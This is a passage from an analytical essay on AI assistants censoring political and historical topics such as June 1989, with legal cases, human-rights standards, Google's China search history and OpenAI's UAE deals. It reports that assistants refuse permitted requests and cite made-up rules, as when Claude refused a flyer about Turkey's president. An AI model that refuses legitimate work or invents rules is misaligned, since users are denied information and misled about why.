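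Applying this to an assistant takes a further step, because the assistant writes its answers itself. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made the choice that the Constitution protects if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to decide what that means. The same doubt applies to some refusals. A company that instructs its model to avoid discussing June 1989 has made an editorial choice, however bad. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president because of a rule that doesn't seem to exist, it is hard to name anyone who had made that choice.

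Barrett also noted that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so foreign control of a platform's rules might weaken the platform's protection. DeepSeek's managers are in China, so the company could have difficulty defending its refusals in an American court as its own editorial choices. Its American users would still have the right to read its answers, as Lamont had the right to receive the *Peking Review*.

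Courts have said little since then about AI output. The first important case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who killed himself after months of intimate exchanges with a chatbot. His mother sued the chatbot's maker, which asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway found that users have such a right and that the company could invoke it, the Free Speech Center reports. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", and let most of the case go ahead.

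The judge left open whether a language model's output is speech, though Courthouse News reported that she had ruled that language models "are not speech". She said the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The law professor Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought this absurd, since speech is words strung together. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had taken the opposite view in a brief to the court, arguing that a model produces text by statistical methods, with no human intent behind it.

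Goldman also thought the company benefited from relying on its users' rights because it didn't have to say who had published the chatbot's words. Saying so could have made it easier to sue for defamation. This advantage is a good reason to be careful with the user's right to receive information, which the company was using against the mother of a dead user. Dobson Santiago worries that companies could escape most regulation if every rule affecting a chatbot had to pass strict constitutional review because someone might want its output. He suggests protecting the ideas and information in the output but not the product's design. These are hard to separate in a chatbot built to hold a lonely teenager's attention, but much easier to separate in a ban on mentioning June 1989, which is aimed at information.

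The *Garcia* case settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, also from May 2025, a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law to ChatGPT's false statement that a radio host was an embezzler. The judge ruled for OpenAI without deciding whether the Constitution protects such output. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* concluded in July 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance. In a pending case described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a mass shooting disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

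Rulings on related subjects differ. In August 2026, Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, refused to block a California law restricting personalised social media feeds for children. He found that the companies had not yet shown that predicting what users will like is a form of expression. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the decision for protecting a company's choice to remove a post but not its choice to recommend one. If courts keep that distinction, an assistant's deliberate refusal to answer may be better protected than much of what it writes, because refusing resembles removing a post.

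Elon Musk's xAI has challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. A trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had sued so late and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court temporarily blocked the law in October.

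None of this justifies a company's refusal to answer when a state ordered it. The principle in *Moody* protects private editorial choices from governments that want to skew public debate, as a government does when it orders silence about its own killings. Anyone defending DeepSeek's refusals to discuss the 1989 killings must show that the state had good reasons for requiring them.

### The Chinese government's reasons

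Chinese officials have publicly explained their reasons for years. In a 2010 white paper, *The Internet in China*, the government declared that the internet within Chinese territory "is under the jurisdiction of Chinese sovereignty". Xi Jinping told a conference in Wuzhen in 2015 that each country may choose how to regulate the internet and that others should not interfere. In 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative applied the idea to AI, calling on companies to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries where they offer their products. People in a country that depends on a few American companies for its information may find this principle attractive.

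Sovereignty gives China the authority to make rules for assistants within its borders, but it doesn't show that a particular rule is justified, just as French sovereignty doesn't make every French law fair. Sovereignty is also a reason against applying Chinese restrictions abroad. When DeepSeek refuses to tell a user in New York about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, it applies a Chinese restriction in the United States, where the law allows the answer. The Oversight Board is worried about this kind of censorship by proxy.

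Officials also want to protect the country from hostile foreign accounts of it. Document No. 9, a leaked internal Chinese Communist Party memo from 2013, warned that "Western anti-China forces" were trying to infiltrate Chinese thinking. Foreign states do run influence campaigns, and the European Union used similar reasoning in March 2022 when it banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik as a threat to public order and security. The EU named the outlets and published its reasons, and RT's French branch was able to challenge the ban in court, though it lost. Even so, the ban is hard to reconcile with the guidance of the UN Human Rights Committee, which generally rejects bans on whole outlets.

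Protecting Chinese people from foreign stories is a poor reason to keep accounts of June 1989 from them. Most of the people who saw the shootings lived in Beijing, and the families who have compiled the list of the dead are Chinese.

The argument from stability is more serious. In February 1989, before the protests began, Deng Xiaoping told US President George H. W. Bush that China needed stability above all and could achieve nothing without it. Many officials of his generation had suffered in the Cultural Revolution and had good reason to fear disorder. In 2019, Wei Fenghe defended the crackdown by pointing to the stability that had followed.

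Public order is a legitimate aim under Article 19, and Mill accepted it. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the police could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. By that standard, a government might stop a speaker from urging a crowd towards Tiananmen Square. A student reading an assistant's answer in her room is much more like the newspaper's reader. Other countries have publicly acknowledged similar killings without collapsing. South Korea convicted two former presidents in 1996 over the military's seizure of power and the Gwangju killings, and Taiwan has an annual public holiday for the victims of a massacre that its government began in February 1947.

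Elected governments also misuse public order as a reason to restrict speech. In January 2023, India ordered YouTube and Twitter to block a BBC documentary about Narendra Modi's conduct during the 2002 riots in Gujarat, in which more than 1,000 people died, most of them Muslims. A government adviser said the film undermined India's sovereignty and integrity. The fact that Indians can vote Modi out doesn't make the documentary a greater threat to public order.

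Party leaders more specifically fear "historical nihilism", their term for accounts of the past that deny the Party's achievements or dwell on its crimes. Document No. 9 describes such accounts as an attack on the Party's right to rule. In a 2013 speech, Xi said the Soviet Union collapsed partly because people there had repudiated Soviet history, Lenin and Stalin, which left the Soviet Communist Party confused and unable to act. In 2021 the internet regulator opened a hotline for reporting historical nihilism online.

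Xi has a point about the Soviet Union, because truth about the past can help to bring down a government. In August 1989, up to two million people in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined hands across their countries to protest against the secret agreement of 1939 that had put them under Soviet control. The Soviet government admitted that December that the agreement existed, and the three countries were independent within two years. But Article 19 allows limits on expression to protect national security or public order, not to keep a ruling party in power. The committee advises that a state may never use the permitted aims to silence people who argue for multi-party democracy, and that punishing a publisher solely for criticising the government or its political system can never be a necessary limit on expression.

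Protecting the honour of martyrs is a more sympathetic reason, because the dead can't answer for themselves. The sons of two of the Langya Mountain soldiers were presumably hurt when a historian questioned what their fathers had done. Germany also criminalises disparaging the memory of the dead, but its law covers any dead person, while China's protects those whom the state honours. Chinese courts have also used their law against people who questioned official figures. In 2021 a court in Nanjing sentenced the blogger Qiu Ziming to eight months in prison after he suggested that more Chinese soldiers had died in a border clash with India than the government had admitted. The UN committee accepts laws that protect reputations if they allow truth as a defence, and considers prison inappropriate for defamation.

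An assistant that refuses to discuss the events of June 1989 in Beijing also does nothing for the soldiers who died there, because it leaves out their deaths along with everyone else's. The government once honoured some of these soldiers as "guardians of the republic".

### June 1989

The three-part test gives different results for different refusals. When a user in Beijing asks DeepSeek what happened in June 1989 and gets the stock message, the refusal fails the first part. A ban on harming "the nation's image" is too vague for users to know which questions are forbidden, and it lets officials decide as they please.

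Public order and national security are permitted aims, so the refusal passes this part of the test if they are the government's real reasons, as it claims. Protecting the nation's image is not a permitted aim. The UN committee also holds that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army, and an account of soldiers shooting civilians is bound to include such criticism.

Even if the refusal had a legitimate aim, it would fail the necessity test. The government would have to identify a threat and show that the withheld answer is directly connected to it. The events happened 37 years ago, and one person is reading about them in private. If officials feared a gathering on the anniversary, they could restrict calls to attend it without restricting accounts of the events.

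A clearer law would remove only the first of these problems. If China published a statute forbidding any description of the killings, everyone would know the rule, but the ban would be no more necessary than before.

### Holocaust denial for a user in Germany

Suppose a user in Berlin asks an assistant for an article claiming that the gas chambers never existed, and the assistant refuses. In Germany, publicly denying the Holocaust in a way that could disturb the peace is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law is precise enough for the user to know that he can't publish the article. It's less clear whether a private answer from an assistant counts as public denial. If it doesn't, the refusal is probably the developer's own choice, and there is no state limit to justify.

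If the law does apply, the aim is legitimate. Denial attacks the rights and reputation of a living community, and Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit incitement to racial or religious hatred.

Necessity is harder to show, because the committee rejects general bans on false opinions about the past. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that denying the Holocaust normally meets the German law's condition about disturbing the peace, so the condition does little to narrow the ban on denial. A long prison sentence for denial alone would therefore be difficult to defend under the committee's guidance. The assistant's refusal is a much smaller restriction, because it withholds one piece of ready-made propaganda and the user can still ask about the Holocaust and the deniers' claims.

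So this refusal passes if it is narrow. It would fail if the assistant also refused to help a teacher show a class how denial works. German law itself exempts teaching and research. The refusal would also fail if the German rule were the only reason for refusing a user in Texas, though a developer could still refuse that user as its own editorial choice.

### A child who asks about a massacre

Finally, suppose a ten-year-old asks what soldiers did to people in the Nanjing massacre of 1937, when the Japanese army killed a great number of Chinese civilians and prisoners. The assistant tells her that the soldiers murdered and abused many people, but does not describe their injuries.

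Often no law requires this limit, and it comes from a parent's setting or the developer's own judgement. There is then no law to assess under the first part of the test. A state that does impose such a limit needs a clear rule, and a ban on anything "unsuitable" would be too vague. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is clearer because it includes graphic depictions of serious injury among the content from which online services must protect children.

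Protecting a child's health is a legitimate aim, and leaving out the gore is a proportionate way to pursue it, because the child still learns who did the killing and who died. Refusing to discuss the massacre would fail the necessity test. So would giving the same limited answer to a 16-year-old writing an essay, or making every adult prove their age before reading about a war. Chinese schools teach children about Nanjing, so the authorities evidently don't think pupils are too young to hear about a massacre.

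American courts are stricter with the state here. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. Syracuse Law Review's *Court Hits Pause on Virginia’s Social Media Restrictions for Minors* quotes the Court's view that a state may support parents' prohibitions, but "it does not follow" that it may stop children from hearing things without their parents' consent. In February 2026 a federal judge used similar reasoning to suspend a Virginia law on children's use of social media. An American law requiring assistants to leave out the injuries would probably be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, though a parent or a developer would be free to leave them out.

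China ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1992. Article 13 of that treaty gives children the freedom to seek and receive information, subject to much the same conditions as Article 19. A 17-year-old in Chongqing who asks about June 1989 therefore has this right under a treaty that binds her government, but she loses the treaty's protection when she turns 18.

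## What developers owe the people who use their assistants

The fifth premise of the argument against refusals is that the developer could act otherwise. A Chinese company that describes the killings of June 1989 may lose its business, while an American company that rejects a foreign government's terms may lose only a market it hasn't entered yet. Any account of what developers owe their users has to allow for that difference.

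The most widely accepted standard is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They aren't a treaty, and no court enforces them directly. Under the principles, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and deal with any harm they are involved in, even where the local government doesn't respect those rights. This partly fills a gap left by Article 19, which gives a user a claim against her government but not against the company that runs the chatbot.

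### Causing a harm, contributing to it, or being linked to it

What a company should do depends on its part in the harm. Ruggie (2016), the political scientist who drafted the principles, distinguishes causing a harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it without contributing.

A clothing company that makes its own staff work unpaid overtime causes harm and should stop. If it keeps changing its orders at the last minute, so that a supplier's staff have to work all night, it contributes to harm. It should stop contributing and use its leverage (its ability to change what the supplier does) to reduce any remaining harm. If the supplier secretly passes the work to a sweatshop, the company is only linked to the harm. Under Principle 19, it should still use its leverage, or gain some, for instance by joining with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after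 asking whether leaving would itself hurt people.

A company should help put right a harm it caused or contributed to, but it need not if it is only linked to the harm. A company's activities include what it fails to do, so it can be at fault for leaving a problem alone.

Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law wherever they operate and also respect internationally recognised human rights. Where they can't fully do both, they should honour those rights as far as circumstances allow and be able to show what they tried. So "the law required it" is a relevant but incomplete answer. The principle doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whether honouring rights "as far as circumstances allow" includes leaving the country.

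### Three developers

DeepSeek's own filter erased the answer about Tank Man, so the company either caused the harm or contributed to it alongside the state. Either way, it should stop what it can. It can't lawfully stop filtering in mainland China, but it seems to have some choice in how much it blocks. Baidu and Doubao work under the same rules, yet Baidu's service blocked far more questions in tests than Doubao's. DeepSeek could probably answer more questions than it does, and it could tell users plainly when it isn't allowed to answer.

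DeepSeek could also stop restricting what its assistant tells users in New York, whom China's Interim Measures don't cover. The excuse that the law requires the restrictions is weakest there, although DeepSeek's managers live in China and may doubt that officials would read the rules so narrowly.

An American company that trains its assistant to suit a foreign monarchy's speech laws at least contributes to the harm, because it does the training itself. Unlike DeepSeek, it can stay out of the market. Its leverage is probably greatest before it signs a contract, when the government still wants the product. The United Nations principles advise companies to examine the risks while still negotiating the contract.

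A model may learn from its training to avoid criticising Thailand's king, even if no government has asked for this. The developer's own product then fails the user in Brisbane. Under the principles, that is close to causing the harm, and leaving a known pattern uncorrected counts as an omission.

The textbook publisher that built a history tutor on Qwen is at first only linked to the harm, because Alibaba trained the restrictions into the model. The publisher has no leverage over Alibaba, since it only downloaded a free file, but it can retrain the model or switch to another one. If a teacher reports that the tutor won't discuss June 1989 and the publisher keeps selling it unchanged, the publisher is knowingly giving pupils a defective tutor and seems to be contributing to the harm.

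An airline that uses Qwen to take bookings bears much less responsibility, because hardly anyone asks its assistant about history. The principles let companies that can't fix everything at once begin with the most severe harms.

### Is a restricted assistant better than none?

Companies that accept a government's restrictions usually argue that users still come out ahead. Applied to an assistant, the argument has five premises:

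1. The government will keep the assistant out unless the company restricts it.
2. The restricted assistant tells people more than the ones they would otherwise use.
3. It does not replace anything better.
4. The company's cooperation does not strengthen censorship in other ways.
5. A company should do whatever gives people the most information.

Therefore the company should offer the restricted assistant.

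The first four premises are factual and may hold in one country but not in another. The fifth is ethical and fits poorly with the Guiding Principles. Under them, the good a company does cannot offset a failure to respect rights, although a company thinking of leaving should consider who would suffer.

People who reject the fifth premise usually think that a company is more responsible for what it does than for what it fails to prevent. A librarian who cuts a chapter out of a history book has censored it in a way that a librarian who closes her library in protest has not, even if the closure leaves her town reading less. That distinction seems right, but it may not justify the closure to people who wanted books on unrelated subjects, such as gardening.

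### Google's censored search engine, 2006 to 2010

The argument has had one long public test, Google's search service in China. Google had offered a Chinese-language search engine since 2000 from servers outside the country. In autumn 2002 it became unavailable in China for about two weeks, and it was slow and unreliable afterwards. Schrage (2006), in *Testimony of Google Inc*, told a US congressional committee that the site was unreachable from China about 10% of the time and that its pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of its Chinese rival Baidu. Between 2003 and 2005, Baidu's share of the Chinese market rose from 2.5% to 46%, while Google's fell below 30%. Google blamed filtering by the companies that carry internet traffic into China.

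In January 2006, Google opened Google.cn, a search site hosted in China that left out results Chinese law forbade. McLaughlin (2006), in *Google in China*, conceded that filtering "clearly compromises our mission" but argued that failing to serve a fifth of the world's population did so "far more severely". Google promised to tell users when it had removed results, to keep its unfiltered Chinese-language site open, and not to store email or other personal data in China. Schrage estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2% of searches, and openly acknowledged that Google also wanted the business.

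Human Rights Watch checked these claims between May and August 2006 by looking up 25 websites, most of them politically sensitive, on four search engines. Google.cn found 17 of them, Microsoft's Chinese search engine 15 and Yahoo's only eight. Baidu linked to all 25, but users in China could not open the blocked ones. When the testers searched Google.cn for "Tiananmen Massacre", most results on the first two pages came from Chinese official media and other sites that gave the government's view, though a few condemned the killings. Microsoft's engine returned no results for the phrase and gave no sign that it had removed any.

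Human Rights Watch concluded that Google and Microsoft gave Chinese users significantly more information than Baidu did, and that Yahoo gave them no more. This is good evidence for the second premise in Google's case, especially because Human Rights Watch accused all three American companies of complicity in censorship. But Yahoo's result shows that a foreign company can make the same argument without giving users more information than a domestic one does.

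Below its search results, Google.cn told users that "a portion of the search results do not appear" because of local laws, regulations and policies, but not which results were missing, how many, or on whose authority. This notice appeared on 22 of 25 test searches, including those for two Chinese celebrities, so it was a poor guide to how much was missing. Google admitted in its *Human rights caucus briefing* (2006) that this was not "a tremendous advance in transparency".

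The first premise was only partly true, because Google.com still worked about nine times out of ten. Users could choose between a fast censored service and a slow one that the state filtered from outside. Since Google.com stayed open, Google could fairly claim that Google.cn didn't replace anything better, though some people presumably stopped using Google.com.

Whether Google's cooperation strengthened censorship is harder to judge. Chinese officials gave companies no list of banned words and sites, according to the summary of a *New York Times Magazine* article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google's China Problem (and China's Google Problem)*. Google therefore had to work out for itself what to remove, which made it a censor in its own right. But its notices may have improved its rivals' conduct. Yahoo's Chinese site added a general notice in July 2006, and in 2010 Index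 on Censorship quoted the view that Google's openness had already changed how other search engines in China worked. But Baidu gave no notice when Human Rights Watch tested it.

### Why Google stopped

In December 2009, Google discovered that attackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted. The attackers seemed to be after the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but they got into only two and saw only limited details, such as subject lines. Separately, someone had been reading the email of dozens of other campaigners for human rights in China, probably after tricking them into giving up their passwords. Google announced that it would no longer censor its search results, citing these discoveries and tighter limits on online speech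 over the previous year.

Google then held talks with the Chinese government for two months. In March 2010, it began sending users of Google.cn to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. Google (2010) said Chinese officials had been "crystal clear" that self-censorship was a non-negotiable legal requirement. An official told the state news agency that Google had "violated its written promise" and was "totally wrong" (China Daily, 2010). Silicon Republic's *China responds to Google censorship decision* quotes the same official as saying that foreign companies must obey Chinese law when they operate in China. A reader in Hong Kong commented under Google's announcement that it had "done no benefit to the people of China".

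In June, officials threatened to revoke Google's licence. The company then replaced the automatic redirect with a page linking to the Hong Kong site, according to Index on Censorship's *Google adopt "new approach" in Chinese censorship battle* (2010). The Great Firewall now blocks Google altogether.

Google never said that its estimate of the benefits had been wrong. But it had expected its presence to help China become more open, and after four years it reported that China was becoming less open. It had also learned that its users' safety and its own security were at stake, as well as access to information. The episode supports the claim that a restricted service can give people more information than its rivals do, but it weakens the claim that only this matters. The debate inside Google continued, and the company worked on Dragonfly, another censored search engine for China, until protests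 by its staff and others helped stop it.

The 2% figure would mean less for an assistant. Someone who searched Google.cn could see that most of the results came from official media and scroll down for something else. An assistant merges its sources into one answer, and what it leaves out can affect answers to questions that don't look political, like the student's question about economic reform in the 1980s.

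### OpenAI's promises on localisation

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) sets out the company's terms for adapting ChatGPT to individual countries. The company explains that governments want assistants that use local languages, obey local laws and reflect local values. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum.

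OpenAI allows localisation to change the language or tone of an answer but promises that it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without giving the information itself. It also promises to point out anything ChatGPT has added.

If a country forbids descriptions of a massacre, ChatGPT might, under this policy, tell a user there that it had left out the number of deaths because of a particular law. This would be much like the librarian handing over the cut book with a slip that names the missing chapter. It would also be a large improvement on Google.cn's notice.

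The promises don't quite fit together, however, because leaving the deaths out of an account of a massacre removes some of its substance. OpenAI presumably means that it may cut facts openly but may not alter them secretly. "Type of information" is also vague, and a notice that "political content" is missing would tell the user almost nothing. OpenAI doesn't explain what it would do if a law banned the notice too. The promise covers legal requirements, so it may not apply to an informal request from an official.

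The biggest gap in these promises is that OpenAI makes them only for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Its promises for every use of its models are broader and mostly concern graver harms. For example, it won't let anyone use its models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. A model that called a massacre a "disturbance" might not break any of those rules. OpenAI also says that the rules in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, apply wherever it deploys them, but it guarantees only to consumers that localisation won't override the principle of objectivity.

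### A version for the government of the UAE

On the day OpenAI published its policy, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a project that falls into this gap. OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's own use. A person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would be consistent with the monarchy's political line.

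That hope was not a contractual commitment, and the details were still unsettled. OpenAI would also keep offering the ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law forbids an answer. A government is entitled to some say in how its office software writes, and a civil servant can still check a slanted answer elsewhere. But civil servants also write school curricula and reply to the public. If one asked about the 2013 mass trial of 94 government critics and got only the official account, that account could reach many people who never used the assistant.

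Nine months later, OpenAI and organisations in Abu Dhabi signed four agreements on government, energy and investment. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) quotes a senior official dating the partnership to early 2026. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a system that helps officials check applications against the government's rules and is already used for food imports. The models run on computers inside the UAE. OpenAI also signed a five-year deal with a G42 subsidiary to bring its models to the country's government, businesses and schools.

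The state news agency's account, carried in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), does not mention a chatbot with a political line or any limits on content. Checking food imports does no harm to historical truth. The schools deal matters more, because if the subsidiary builds a history tutor on OpenAI's models, it's unclear whether the promises made to consumers would also cover pupils. Neither side appears to have said publicly whether the version Albergotti described was ever finished.

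OpenAI also has a financial interest in staying on good terms with the UAE. An Emirati fund bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) reports that the company was seeking more money from the region when it signed the November deals. This doesn't show that the investors gained influence over what the models write, but a company has less leverage over a government whose money it needs.

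The partnership also fits poorly with OpenAI's stated aims. OpenAI (2025) presented its programme for national partnerships as a way to spread "democratic AI" and offer an alternative to AI that authoritarian governments use to consolidate power. The programme's first partner, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties.

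### Other companies' published rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models, though the documents differ in what they cover. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant should by default give the facts and describe significant viewpoints fairly. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should likewise give balanced information where people reasonably disagree, but state well-supported facts plainly even when they are unwelcome. On the June 1989 crackdown in Beijing, either document would favour an answer that states that soldiers shot civilians and sets out the argument over whether the crackdown was justified.

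Anthropic's honesty rules also apply to sanitisation, because they forbid Claude to create a false impression through selective emphasis. A business that builds on Claude may restrict the subjects Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's promise is stronger on this point, since its consumers are supposed to learn why something is missing, but Anthropic's minimum also protects people who use Claude through another company's product.

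Anthropic's constitution treats undermining people's access to accurate information as a sign that someone is using power illegitimately, and the company's usage policy has barred customers from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. OpenAI's localisation policy is more specific about what users see when a law requires the assistant to omit something.

Google's guidelines for its Gemini assistant favour presenting several viewpoints on disputed political subjects. xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its assistant, Grok, in 2025. Outsiders can check such instructions for a political line more easily than they can check a broad principle like Google's, but the instructions don't show what the model learned in training. For Chinese assistants, the nearest public equivalent may be the national standard.

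These documents record what developers intend, which isn't always what their models do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited a rule against flyers about "any political figure" but did not apply it to Donald Trump. In one test, OpenAI's five models were less willing to write posts critical of China than uncontroversial ones, although the Model Spec calls for objectivity. Published rules are useful mainly because outsiders can compare such results with them.

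### Four courses open to a developer

When a government demands that an assistant not discuss an event, the developer can restrict the assistant everywhere, restrict it only in that country and notify users, leave the market, release the model's weights for anyone to run, or combine these options.

| Course | Users in that country lose | Users elsewhere lose | What users learn about the restriction |
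|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict everywhere | The account of the event | The same account, though their own law allows it | Usually nothing |
| Restrict locally, with notice | The account of the event | Nothing | That a law removed something, and ideally what |
| Leave the market | The whole service, unless they can get round a block | Nothing | That the company left, if they hear of it |
| Release unrestricted weights | Nothing, if they can get and run the model | Nothing | Little, unless they compare it with a restricted assistant |

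Applying a state's restrictions in every country is the worst option for users, and its only real advantage is that the company maintains a single product. DeepSeek has largely done this, and the weights it released keep some of the restrictions.

A company that leaves a country avoids becoming a censor, but its users there lose answers about medicine and homework as well as politics. When Google left mainland China, it could at least send people to its Hong Kong site. A company that leaves also gives up whatever influence it had and loses its customers to local rivals. MacKinnon (2010), who studied Chinese censorship, testified to a US congressional commission in June 2010 about the part Google's rival Baidu played in carrying it out.

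Models with freely available weights are the hardest for a government to control. Albergotti points out that such models are becoming small enough to run on a phone, and that dissidents could share versions that give answers critical of their rulers. A person who runs one privately leaves no record on a company's server. But most people use whatever app is easiest, and the Beijing students who were given free access to blocked news mostly ignored it until someone encouraged them to read it. Once people have a copy, the developer can't correct or withdraw it, and a government can retrain the model to follow its own line.

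In most cases, therefore, it seems best for the company to restrict answers only in the country concerned and to show users a specific notice, provided that the law removes little and lets the company admit the restriction. If a government wants the assistant to give false answers or hide that anything is missing, the company would have to deceive its users to stay, so it is better to leave. It is also better to leave if a government wants the names of people who ask.

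### Reasons for caution

Developers have better reasons for caution than fear of bad publicity, such as the risk that a repressive government will punish local staff for a decision made at headquarters. Google said in January 2010 that its employees in China had known nothing about the decision to stop censoring, and repeated in March that nobody should hold them responsible. A company with offices in a repressive country can't simply ignore the law there, but this doesn't excuse companies that have no staff in the country.

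Users can suffer even more. Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about four government critics, who were then convicted, according to Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom*. People tell an assistant far more than they type into a search box, so its records could be more dangerous. That is a reason to collect less data and store it abroad, as Google did when it kept Gmail out of China, but it does little to justify withholding a historical account. With the flyer against the King of Thailand, the assistant could warn the user about the law and then help, which would protect a protester in Thailand while still helping one in Brisbane.

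Developers also have reason to worry about legal liability. Chinese regulators can suspend a service, and French investigators are examining Grok's posts about Auschwitz. The risk is greater with language models because their answers vary and users can sometimes trick them into ignoring their restrictions. A developer can't guarantee that its assistant will never produce a forbidden sentence, so it may block the whole subject.

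### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Oversight Board found that models were more reluctant to criticise repressive governments, and in July 2026 it recommended that AI companies disclose what governments ask of them, from training to release and afterwards, and explain how they responded. The Board said companies should also publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. They should tell users clearly when a law, a company policy or government pressure has affected an answer, and name the country and the restriction. They should look for restrictions that their models have picked up unintentionally, and fix them. They should also document all this for the businesses and governments that build on their models.

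The testing would take little work. The Board's study needed only 1,400 requests for each model, and a developer could run that many whenever it updates a model. Fixing what the tests find is harder, because retraining a model to write flyers about one king may make its answers less careful elsewhere, and changing the training text is a much bigger job. Documentation is easy to write, though a company may not like telling customers about its model's faults. The documentation would help the textbook publisher, which otherwise has to find the gaps in its history tutor itself.

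The obstacles to disclosure are mostly political. Google has published figures on government requests to remove content since 2010, so companies can do it. But a government that asks for a favour privately will be annoyed to see the request published, and some countries may forbid a company to reveal it. The Board's version covers informal pressure, which OpenAI's promise about legal requirements may miss. That part is also the hardest to enforce, because outsiders can't easily learn about a hint an official gives in private.

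The notices are the most difficult technically. A filter that blocks an answer because of a particular law can show which law applies, but a refusal that comes from training has no recorded reason attached, and the Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. If the company told the model to explain its refusals, users might get more invented rules like the one about Turkey's president. A separate program could recognise questions that fall under a known restriction and attach a notice written by people, but it would miss restrictions nobody knew about.

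The Board cannot make most companies do any of this. Meta must respond to its recommendations, but the other companies whose models it tested can ignore them. DeepSeek could lose its business by complying. If it showed users in China a notice that named June 1989 and the rule against discussing it, they would learn that there was something to discuss, and the regulator could treat the notice itself as a violation.

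## When a government demands truth or neutrality from AI

The Oversight Board can only recommend that AI companies be open about political pressure. A government could compel them to be, or go further and order assistants to be truthful and neutral. The United States has moved in that direction since 2025. Such an order might protect historical truth, but it would also give officials a say in what counts as true.

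### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A developer may still build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it.

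The order's main example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures. The order doesn't name the model, but the description fits Google's Gemini. In February 2024, people who asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 got some images showing Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google soon stopped the tool from drawing people. It explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where that was clearly wrong. It restored the feature that August.

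Depicting the Nazi army as racially mixed distorted history, because it hid the racism at the centre of the regime. But no state had caused the distortion, and Google corrected it because of public ridicule, not a law. The episode is good evidence that developers' values can distort the past, but weaker evidence that a government needs to correct them.

Few historians would object to the truth-seeking principle, but the neutrality principle is less even-handed than its name suggests. DEI is the only ideology the order names, and the order defines it to include concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as well as the suppression of facts about race or sex.

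From the 1930s, for example, the US government generally refused to insure mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. An assistant would be accurate to report this, but if it called the policy systemic racism, as many historians would, an official could object that it was promoting a dogma. Like "massacre" and "rebellion", "systemic racism" combines a factual claim with a judgement. A company that wants a federal contract might drop the term, or train its model to avoid the subject.

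### What agencies must ask of sellers

The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance for agencies. The office's director issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on 11 December, three weeks late. According to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, companies that want federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

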